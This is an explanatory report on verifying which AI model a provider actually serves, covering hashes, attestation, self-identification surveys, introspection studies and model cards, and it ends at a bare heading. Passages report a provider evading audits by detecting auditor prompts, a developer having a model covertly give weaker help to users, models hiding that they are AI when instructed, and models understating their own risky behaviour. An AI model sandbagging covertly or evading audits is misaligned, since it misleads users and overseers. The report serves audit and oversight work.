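# How to establish what a deployed AI model is: independent records and self-description

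## What has to be established about a deployed model

A deployed AI model is a trained model that a company runs on its servers and offers to users through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). The company that trains the model is its developer, and the company that runs it for users is its provider. One firm often does both. Users see the model's name and its answers but not its weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the architecture, determine how it computes its output. Hospitals, regulators and researchers need to know which model is answering them, what its developer made it from, and whether it is the same model that was tested.

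A name is a poor guide to any of this. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the Chinese developer's list of updates to its API, records eleven successive versions under the name "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and April 2026. On 31 July 2026 the company changed the model behind another name, "deepseek-v4-flash". It kept the architecture and size and redid only the post-training, the late stage that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. According to DeepSeek's own benchmark scores, this raised the small model's performance on agent tasks far above that of the preview version of its larger counterpart. Customers did not have to change their software. Six weeks later the company retired that model too and pointed the same name to a newer one.

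### From training data to one response

The process that produces a model's responses begins with data. A developer collects text, code and images, then filters, cleans and divides them, and each step changes what the model will learn. Anyone who slips material into the collection also changes what it will learn. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) warns that small manipulations during training can leave lasting behaviours that stay hidden. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) distinguishes data provenance, the history of the data from origin to final state, from model provenance, the history of how people built, trained and modified the model. The word "lineage" covers both the data and the parent models behind a model.

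Training turns the data into weights, but the weights also depend on other factors, such as the learning rate, the order of the examples and the random starting values. According to *SciCheck* (2026), which presents a framework for verifying training runs, most integrity tools check the data rather than the training process, and none of them produces a record that an independent party could audit.

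The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, produces another checkpoint. If an audit report refers to "the model" without identifying a checkpoint, readers can't tell which version was audited.

Engineers then write the chosen checkpoint to files, copy the files and often convert them. Much compression happens at this stage, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, say four instead of sixteen, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Smaller files stored with the weights hold settings and text templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) argues that these files deserve the same protection as the weights, because someone who edits them can change how the deployed application behaves.

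Next a server loads the files, and a compiler translates the computation for the server's chip. When users complained in April 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded one model file that never changed (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may well have been true, but an unchanged file does not guarantee unchanged output, as the company found a year later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs from August and September 2025, all in the systems around the weights. A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, a server misconfiguration corrupted some output, and a compiler fault affected another model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

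That machinery is the serving stack, which is everything around the weights that shapes an answer. It includes numerical precision, sampling settings, filters, tools and the system prompt, which is standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text. It may also include a router, a program that decides which model gets each request. Routing is spreading, and Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, wrote that it turns models into interchangeable commodities. Safety rules can also trigger routing. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some requests about virology or toxicology that a user sends to Opus 5.5 go to the less capable Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label identifying the model that answered, but the provider writes both. API customers get automatic switching only if they configure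 it.

A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and as a last step the server usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same weights in the same stack can therefore give two different answers to the same question, so a single odd reply is weak evidence that anything has changed.

### Four questions

"Which model is this?" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

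1. Which weights are running?
2. What did the developer make them from?
3. What serving stack surrounds them?
4. Does all this match what somebody tested?

Someone can know a model's exact weights without knowing anything about its lineage. *LSRI* acknowledges that its prototype ties a deployed model to a verified file but does not capture which datasets and training steps produced that file. Public records only partly fill this gap. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced flawed models through code, packages, derivative models and finished applications, and found that existing metadata and tools link these forms of reuse only partially.

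The stack can also change while the weights stay fixed. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of declining quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that capped the length of answers. The company found that its API and inference layer were unaffected. The prompt line alone lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, a drop that Anthropic had not detected in several weeks of internal testing before release. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) concluded that published benchmark scores obtained with an older system prompt mislead people who now get a newer one.

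The question of matching has a precise form. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the probability that the service gives it. An honest service satisfies

P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x of the kind that users send.

Substitution means serving a different model, or an altered version, under the claimed model's name. Cai and colleagues include smaller models from the same family, quantized copies, fine-tuned variants and models from other families. Their equation requires the served model to behave the same as the claimed one, so a new system prompt can break it even if the weights are unchanged. An auditor can only sample this behaviour, so agreement on a few hundred prompts doesn't establish agreement on the rest.

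### An audit in March, a hospital in June

Suppose an auditor tests a medical assistant in March and finds that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. In April the provider fine-tunes it on clinical material. In May the provider quantizes the result to save memory, and in June it installs a router that sends some requests to a second model. The name on the website stays the same. A hospital about to sign a contract asks whether the March audit still applies.

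Fine-tuning alone could have overturned the result. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to fifteen models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of the same base, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, while a different medical fine-tune did so for only 4.8%. The direction of the effect also varies between tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found that medical fine-tuning helped in some cases and hurt in others, but there UltraMedical was the one model whose safety consistently improved. The hospital therefore learns very little from knowing only that the provider fine-tuned the model, and needs tests of that checkpoint on requests like its own.

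Compression can also damage a model in ways that the usual quality checks miss. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the eleven combinations that used two popular four-bit methods, while the mildest formats changed refusal rates by less than three points. The largest models in the study had about seven billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to much larger ones. A provider's report that quality is unchanged after compression therefore doesn't establish that the behavior an auditor measured is unchanged too.

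Finally, because of the router, the March score may describe only some of the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test of professional tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those its safeguards diverted to the older Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also differ in difficulty, so the gap does not cleanly compare the two models. But a single score for a routed service is still an average across models, weighted by how many tasks each one handles, and that depends on who the users are and what they ask.

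The answer to the hospital's question is therefore no, at least without new tests. Even if the provider had changed nothing since March, the hospital would still have needed some evidence of that. According to the summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verifying AI development, proof of which version is running would let an auditor or user tell the evaluated model from a modified one for which the results no longer hold.

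### How a description comes to be false

The provider might tell the hospital that it serves the audited model. If that is untrue, the provider has most likely made an honest mistake. Anthropic's engineers, for example, did not know about their compiler fault while it was degrading answers. Providers also change their plans. DeepSeek (2026) announced that all requests for its V4 Pro model would go to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, but it kept V4 Pro in service after users objected, so anyone who relied on the announcement would have recorded the wrong model.

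A provider can also profit by billing for a large model and running a smaller or quantized one. Cai and colleagues describe how such a provider could avoid detection by recognising an auditor's standard prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. They also mention a more benign case, in which a provider under heavy load reroutes requests to a less busy variant without telling anyone.

An intruder, or an insider acting without permission, can make a provider's sincere description of its model false. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users. Its developer, xAI, said that an employee had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). xAI also admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for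 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

Developers sometimes withhold facts about a deployed model. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without disclosing that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this became known only after Kimi employees examined the model. Kimi's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, describes an authorized commercial partnership, but customers had still lacked a basic fact about the model's lineage. A developer may also have a safety rationale for concealment. Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give deliberately less effective help with building frontier language models, without notifying the user, on the grounds that people can probe visible safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using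 Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry and the company's reversal that June. The system card, a long document on the model and its safety tests, had mentioned the practice, but the model's answers gave no sign of it.

These cases call for different defences. Good internal records will reveal most honest mistakes, and may reveal an intruder who cannot alter them. Records offer little protection against a provider or developer who has sole control of them and intends to mislead.

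### Hashes, signatures, commitments and logs

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit value for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. Two people can compare hashes to learn whether they hold identical checkpoints, but not how much two checkpoints differ, because a lightly compressed copy fails to match just as an unrelated model does.

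A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message using a private key, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows which private key was used to sign the message and that nobody has altered the message since. It does not show that the message is true or that the key's owner signed it, because someone who steals the key can also sign with it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes recording hashes or signatures at several points along the data supply chain so that people can check the data's integrity at each one.

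A commitment is a published value that fixes secret data without revealing it. A developer can take the weights w, append a long random number r, and publish c = H(w, r), where H is a hash function. If the developer later shows w and r to an auditor, the auditor can recompute c and confirm that the developer committed to these weights earlier. The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about w. The procedure does not ensure that w was the right model.

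An audit log records events, such as model changes or requests, so that someone can check them later, but the provider can usually edit a log kept on its own machines. A transparency log is public and append-only. Each new state of the log carries a hash that depends on all earlier entries, so anyone who has kept an old hash can detect a later deletion or alteration. *LSRI* suggests entering the hashes of training datasets in such a log before training begins, which would stop a developer from changing the recorded lineage later without detection. Neither kind of log shows events that nobody entered.

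### Independent of the model, or of its maker

A record is independent of a party it concerns if that party could not make it false on its own without detection. Much confusion comes from not saying which party is meant. A server log of which checkpoint was loaded is independent of the model if the model cannot write to it, because the entry stays the same whatever the model tells users about its name. But the log is not independent of the provider. The same is true of DeepSeek's change log, despite its detail, and of Clinton's account of the frozen file.

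In the hospital's case, suppose the auditor computed and kept a hash of the March checkpoint. The provider cannot alter that value. But if the hospital asks the provider for the hash of the model running in June, the provider can copy the March value from the audit report and sign it with a valid key. Someone or something other than the provider has to take the June measurement. An auditor with access to the servers could do it, but the auditor's own ties to the provider would then matter. The processor could also do it through hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a report about the software and data loaded on it. The hospital would then be trusting the chip's designer and manufacturer, as the AViD summary points out, and the way they manage their keys.

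## What models say about themselves

The easiest way for the hospital to find out which model is running in June is to ask it. The assistant will almost certainly give a name, and the name may be right. But a model answering in a chat window cannot open its own weights file and compute the hash. It generates its name as it generates any other text, from probabilities over the next word, which depend on what the developer trained it on and any text the provider has placed before the question. Such an answer is a self-report, a term that also covers a model's output about its origin or likely behaviour.

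### Where the name comes from

Most training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. That text says plenty about existing AI assistants and almost nothing about a model that hasn't been released. Unless the developer supplies the right name later, the model may identify itself as one of those existing assistants, as Li, Zhuang and colleagues explain in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024). *Who do LLMs self identify as*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, gives a plausible history of how these answers changed. Soon after ChatGPT came out, nearly every new assistant named OpenAI as its maker, because the training text contained almost no other examples of assistants. Later models were trained on text about more assistants, and their answers began to depend on context. For example, a question in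 Chinese now makes "DeepSeek" a more likely answer.

Developers correct a model that misidentifies itself with identity training, which is fine-tuning on examples that contain the right name. This can work quickly. People accused Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, of being ChatGPT under another label after it named OpenAI as its developer. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same prepared reply naming iFLYTEK, though a filter in front of the model could have produced that reply.

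Training on the outputs of other models can lead a model to misidentify itself. Developers sometimes train one model on another's answers, a practice known as distillation. The web also contains many chatbot transcripts, which end up in training data whether or not developers want them. If the transcripts include sentences in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude, the new model learns those sentences too.

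The system prompt can override all of this. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, with no system prompt identifying them. Both answered Claude 2.0. That was a leading question, but the next experiment did not depend on one. The researchers added a single line to the system prompt that gave the model either its true name or a rival's, then had it match the two names to words such as "I" and "mine" or "they" and "theirs". When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o matched its own name to the first-person words and Gemini's to the third-person words on 98% of items. When told it was Gemini, it did so on 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less in the reverse test, from 81% to 44%. The method even worked with "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up.

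Newer models also follow such instructions. *RealityTest*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures whether models disclose that they are AI when a user tries to find out. Adding one sentence that forbade disclosure cut the disclosure rate to between 3% and 27% across the models tested. Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to under 5%. The benchmark tests whether a model discloses that it is an AI, not which model it is, but the provider can control both with the same kind of instruction.

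Providers often tell a model its name for innocent reasons. According to 16x Eval, which makes a tool for testing models, the routing service OpenRouter began adding each model's name to requests because so many users had complained of confused answers about the model's identity. A less honest provider could do the same to give a cheap model the name of an expensive one. If the model occasionally gave its usual name, a filter could replace that name before the user saw it.

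### How often models get it wrong

In 2024, Li and colleagues carried out the first systematic study. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, stopping if the model made a mistake about its identity. Seven models (26%) did, most often by naming the wrong creator. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the rate describes a generation of models that few people use now.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 survey of 102 models, collected 56 responses per model without a system prompt, using 32 different prompts in English and Chinese and repeating some of them. It excluded another 25 models because every available provider had added hidden instructions to them. The introduction says 36 models gave another model's name, while the results section says 38 did and counts 64 as consistent. The correct figure is probably 38, since 38 and 64 add up to 102.

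In the survey, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a wrong identity in 77% of responses, Kimi K2.5 in 39% and DeepSeek V3 in 16%. Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong identity only in Chinese, where it named ChatGPT in answer to one question and DeepSeek in answer to another. The survey's script searched for the names of other models and companies in both the answers and the reasoning that some models write first, so some of the errors it counted may have appeared only in the reasoning.

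The larger and more careful August survey asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers per model. To detect hidden instructions, it sent each provider the message "hi" and checked how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) the provider counted in the request. A count above about ten meant that somebody had added text. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once.

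That figure sounds worse than it is. A model that gives a wrong name with probability p per answer will do so at least once in 320 independent answers with probability

1 − (1 − p)^320,

which for an error rate of only 0.3% already comes to 62%. The median model in the survey was wrong in under 1% of its answers, and the overall rate was about 8%. So a single wrong name from a model is unremarkable, while a model that gives wrong names most of the time is unusual.

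More recent models show the same spread. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, an undated page from a company that provides access to many developers' models, reports 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. The models named the correct vendor in 84.5% of answers and a different vendor in 8.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were right every time, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI in 77.1% of its answers and DeepSeek in only 8.4%. Its predecessor, V4 Flash, was right in 96.6%. The page doesn't describe the prompts or settings used, so these rates are a rough guide. Still, such a large drop between neighbouring versions suggests that correct naming depends on specific training that a developer can omit or undo without noticing.

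All these surveys asked models about their identity more or less directly, whereas Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid the questions in stories, puzzles and pictures. One AI agent conducted the conversation, a second decided whether to follow up, up to three times, and a third judged the outcome. Each of 16 models went through 90 conversations, or 120 if it could process images. The strict error rate was the share of all conversations in which the model directly gave a wrong identity as its own, not counting guesses and role play. It ranged from 0% to 82%, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate.

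The comparison of versions is the most useful part. The strict rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that stronger identity training caused this but did not test it. The AI judge made every final verdict, and when they checked some of its verdicts by hand, they found it inconsistent in distinguishing direct from indirect claims. That could shift the exact rates, but the judge would have to be very inconsistent to produce a fall of 50 or 60 points.

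### What a wrong name is evidence of

In January 2026 a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, selected Claude Opus 4.5, thought the answers looked weak, and asked which Claude model was running. The model replied that it was Claude Sonnet 4 and gave a dated version identifier. A model can learn such identifiers from public documentation and code, so the user's report, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), is wrong to argue that one this specific must have come from the live system. A reply on Google's forum gave roughly the same explanation, which is plausible, and added that the system strictly enforces the user's selection. That may also be true, but the user had no way to check it, and when asked again, the model gave another name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

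Bayes' rule shows how much weight the name can bear. Let w be the observation of a wrong name. It multiplies the odds that the provider has substituted another model by

P(w | substituted) / P(w | genuine).

If ZenMux's rate applies, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash names OpenAI with probability 0.771. Another model could do so with probability at most 1, so an answer naming OpenAI raises the odds that a different model is answering by a factor of at most 1.3. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes in roughly a thousand answers, so a wrong name from it would be much more surprising and worth investigating, though a changed system prompt would explain it as well as a changed model would.

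A correct name is even weaker evidence. A provider that substitutes a model can put the expected name in the system prompt, which makes the substitute about as likely as the genuine model to give the correct answer. The hospital would therefore learn almost nothing if the assistant gave the name of the March model.

A wrong name may be a sign of copying, and Kimi is the best example. In the August survey, when Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95 to 100% of the time. This fits well with Anthropic's accusation that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax, distilled Claude on an industrial scale, through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. By contrast, Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of answers, but the wrong names varied among more than a dozen, which looks more like a lack of identity training than the influence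 of any one source.

But the same reasoning would implicate almost every developer. Claude has called itself DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese, and an OpenAI model answered in French that the user could call it Google Assistant. A reader of *Some models don’t identify with their official name* asked whether each wrong name showed whose outputs the developer had trained on. Another replied that this was extremely unlikely, since models with older training data and no name in their fine-tuning will say they are Siri or Alexa, and nobody distilled those. Even a consistent wrong name shows at most that text associated with one assistant strongly influenced the model, not whether the developer bought that text, scraped it from public pages or extracted it against the owner's terms.

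Li and colleagues argued the opposite, that wrong names come from hallucination (fluent but invented output) and not from copying. They compared how often models used each part of speech when answering the same questions. Two sizes of GPT-2 had very similar frequencies, while the models that had misnamed themselves differed clearly from the models they had named. This is decent evidence against the simplest suspicion, that a company was reselling ChatGPT under its own label. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained partly on another's answers need not use parts of speech in the same proportions. In the accompanying survey of 208 users, 30% attributed such errors to plagiarism, so a wrong name can harm a company even if it copied nothing.

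A correct name doesn't rule out training on another company's model outputs either. The fall in errors from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 shows how much the answers can change between versions, but not where either version's training data came from. Even an answer inherited from a parent model may name the wrong company. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so if Composer 2 had inherited K2.5's tendency to name Anthropic, it would have named a company that made neither model. Establishing descent requires comparing the models' weights or their behaviour over many prompts.

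### Asking a model how it will behave

The hospital might care less about the name than about whether the assistant will refuse a dangerous request, and it could ask the assistant about that too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such answers are reliable. They used nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of discrimination, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and giving in to users who push back. They tested twelve model entries from six laboratories. Three frontier models were each entered twice, once with low-effort reasoning and once with none.

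Each evaluation is divided into conditions, each with a measured rate. In the test of giving in to users, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked the model to predict its rate for every condition and computed the correlation r between the predicted and measured rates. An r of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and an r near 0 means they don't help identify the riskier conditions.

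A model might predict its own behaviour fairly well just by describing a typical AI assistant, because assistants resemble one another. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also had an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, make the predictions from each model's record on other conditions.

| What the predictor had to go on | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
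|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The model's results on other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (outside analyst with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |

When models had only a description to go on, their predictions about themselves were almost no use. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. Predictions scored 0.24 when the question was about the model itself and 0.28 when it was about AI agents in general. That difference is within the margin of error, so the general question did no worse, but the result doesn't show that it did better. Each model's predictions also fitted its own behaviour (0.27) about as well as they fitted the other models' behaviour (0.25). A method that assumed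 each model would act like the average of the others, without consulting the model, scored 0.53.

The result for the outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, matters most for oversight. Given the same record, the analyst predicted better than the model itself, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be a better forecaster than the smaller models in the study, but the models also did no better when they read their own record than when they read another model's, which is hard to square with any private source of information. The useful information was in the record, which an outsider can also read.

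Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, clearly lowered the rates they gave on the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour. The difference was about 15 percentage points, or 9 points when the models could see the exact questions. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main findings, but a difference in this direction is the more worrying one for a hospital that wants reassurance about safety.

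The study has limits. On some tests the models behaved so similarly that there were almost no individual differences to predict. They differed most on the tests of agents carrying out long tasks, but there they saw only the opening situation, and forecasting a long interaction from its first step is hard for anybody. Frontier models were not detectably better at self-report than small ones, though the interval (−0.12 to +0.17) is compatible with a modest advantage. Predictions made from the exact questions still added a little information after controlling for the average behaviour of other models (partial correlation 0.12). This might reflect slight self-knowledge, or only that the models had read the questions well.

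### Evidence for introspection

Other researchers have found models reporting facts about themselves that a description of the typical assistant could not supply. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reviews this work. Betley and colleagues (2025), among others, found that models that had learned an unstated policy from training examples could sometimes describe it. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, inserted patterns of activity into a running network and asked the model whether it detected anything. As Blandfort and Pawar note, Anthropic reported that this ability grew with the models' general capability.

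Atkinson and colleagues added an experiment that rules out common sense as the source of the answers. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had five random weights, p₁ to p₅, for attributes such as price and noise, and preferred the product with the higher score

U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each x is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The training examples showed only the choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. At an early checkpoint its choices already followed the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Nobody had trained it to give these reports, and since the weights were random, it could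 not have guessed them from what people usually want in a washing machine.

The researchers also count a report as introspection only if it is true and caused by the thing it describes. A name copied from the system prompt doesn't qualify, even if it is correct. To check whether choosing and reporting had a common cause, they trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair, and estimated how much each component contributed to each task. The patterns of contribution for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, which suggests that the accurate reporters used some of the same components for both.

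This is evidence that a self-report can have the right sort of cause, at least in a narrow setting. But the two groups overlapped, so the method can tell the groups apart overall but cannot certify a single model, and a low score is not strong evidence that a report is false. Sceptics have also questioned earlier results. Atkinson and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found that similarity between models explained most of the special insight models seemed to have into their own language judgments.

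The positive and negative findings conflict less than they seem to. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to report something present in the computation that produces a single answer, but a rate of behaviour across hundreds of situations is not present in any one computation. When they fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the models became better at predicting the behaviour in question, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The hospital's question about refusals also concerns a rate, across many patients and phrasings.

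Even a much better test of introspection would not help the hospital identify the model. Atkinson and colleagues' method requires access to the weights and the network's internal activity, which a user of a hosted service does not have. An auditor with that access could hash the weights and compare the result with the March value, without asking the model anything.

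## Model cards and other statements by developers

Instead of questioning the assistant, the hospital could read what the assistant's developer has published. For a large model, this is usually a model card, which describes the model, or a system card, which is longer and also reports safety tests. The people who write these documents know things the hospital could not learn by questioning the model, such as what happened during training, but they also work for the company that sells the model.

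### From the model card to the system card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted buyers and policymakers to compare models on fairness as well as the usual measures of performance, so they asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections they suggested. One gives the model's release date, version, type, licence and a contact, and others cover metrics, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards, for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. A version number identifies models like these fairly well, because they have no system prompt or router.

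Developers adopted model cards unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers filled in the training section most often and tended to skip limitations and evaluation. The study also found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so developers had some incentive to write better ones.

The largest companies moved to system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. An early example, OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4, came with a technical report in which the company declined to give the model's size, architecture or training data, citing competition and safety. System cards have since grown very long, but they include little more about how developers made the models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training takes up about a page, while the sections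 on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model take up about fifty.

Developers also revise the cards. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its more permissive counterpart, Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that had been labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anyone who had saved the first version would have credited those results to the wrong configuration. Six days after the GPT-6 Astra card came out, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built only after training the model. This matters because a developer can train a model, even by accident, to pass a test that already exists. When OpenAI updated two other models that October, it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). That is good practice, but a reader still has to know which update is running to pick the right card.

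### Sorting the statements in one card

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card's statements differ greatly in who could detect that they were false.

Any customer can check some of a developer's statements. Fable is on general sale, so outsiders can rerun public benchmarks on it and count how often it refuses requests. They can also test claims from the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), such as output up to 30% faster than the previous version's. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users insisted in July that Fable 5 had got worse, and that within a day an outside benchmarking firm showed that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post also says that the weights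 had not changed, which is probably right, though no benchmark can establish it.

Checking other statements requires access that most people don't have. Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations it approves, so few outsiders could repeat the trial in which teams of experts used it on biological problems. Mowshowitz quotes the result that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The card also covers tests by the UK's AISI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It also includes studies of the network's internal activity, which can't be repeated without the model's weights.

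Readers have to take the rest on trust, including how often the model cheated on tasks during training, because the evidence is in Anthropic's own logs. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the card's summary of training and those in earlier cards, which disclosed little. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

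A single benchmark comparison can involve claims that differ in who can check them. In the table that paddo describes from the version 5.1 card, Fable scored about five points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. Anyone can rerun the test on Fable, but only an approved organisation can rerun it on Mythos. To confirm that the safeguards explain the whole gap, someone would have to switch them off or establish that both products run on the same weights.

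Some of developers' most important statements are judgements. Anthropic decided that the 5.2 models reached neither its next threshold for biological risk nor a threshold for autonomy. Mowshowitz agreed about biology, though he wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching the threshold. He disagreed about autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. Outsiders can argue with a judgement only if the developer publishes the measurements and the rule for applying them.

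None of this establishes which weights a card describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models opens with two product names for two configurations of one model. Neither name identifies a particular set of weights, because Anthropic could fine-tune the model and keep both names. OpenAI's GPT-4 card was slightly more specific. It gave results for versions labelled GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch, but only OpenAI could match those labels to files. Printing a hash of the weights would help an auditor with access to the company's servers, but it wouldn't help a hospital without that access.

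Even a checkpoint identifier would not fully specify a deployed model, because the same checkpoint can run with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several such variants of one checkpoint. An early variant had no separate filters for biology, and it rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, told OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding does not mean that customers were ever exposed. Still, within about two weeks, a tester could have accurately reported either that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests or that it always did, depending on the variant. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, the day of the release. A test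 result from before that date is useful to a customer only if the tester says which variant produced it.

### How much developers disclose

The best overall measure of how much companies disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of the index. The team designed a set of indicators, sent them to outside reviewers, and in April 2025 asked 23 companies to submit reports about themselves. Seven did, and the team wrote reports on six others. It scored all thirteen, gave the companies a chance to respond, and then finalized the scores. A company's total, out of 100, is the sum of its scores in three domains: what went into the model, the model itself, and its release and use.

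The thirteen companies averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while the other twelve averaged only about 36. Writer and AI21 Labs also did well, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The previous year's average was 58, but the team had since changed both the indicators and the set of companies, so greater secrecy does not explain the whole fall.

A high score means only that a company has disclosed a lot. The team could check whether a company had described its training data, but not whether the description matched the data. The scores also predate every model released in 2026. A low score is still informative, because if a developer says nothing about a model's origins, the hospital has no claim to test.

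### When the statement and the model differed

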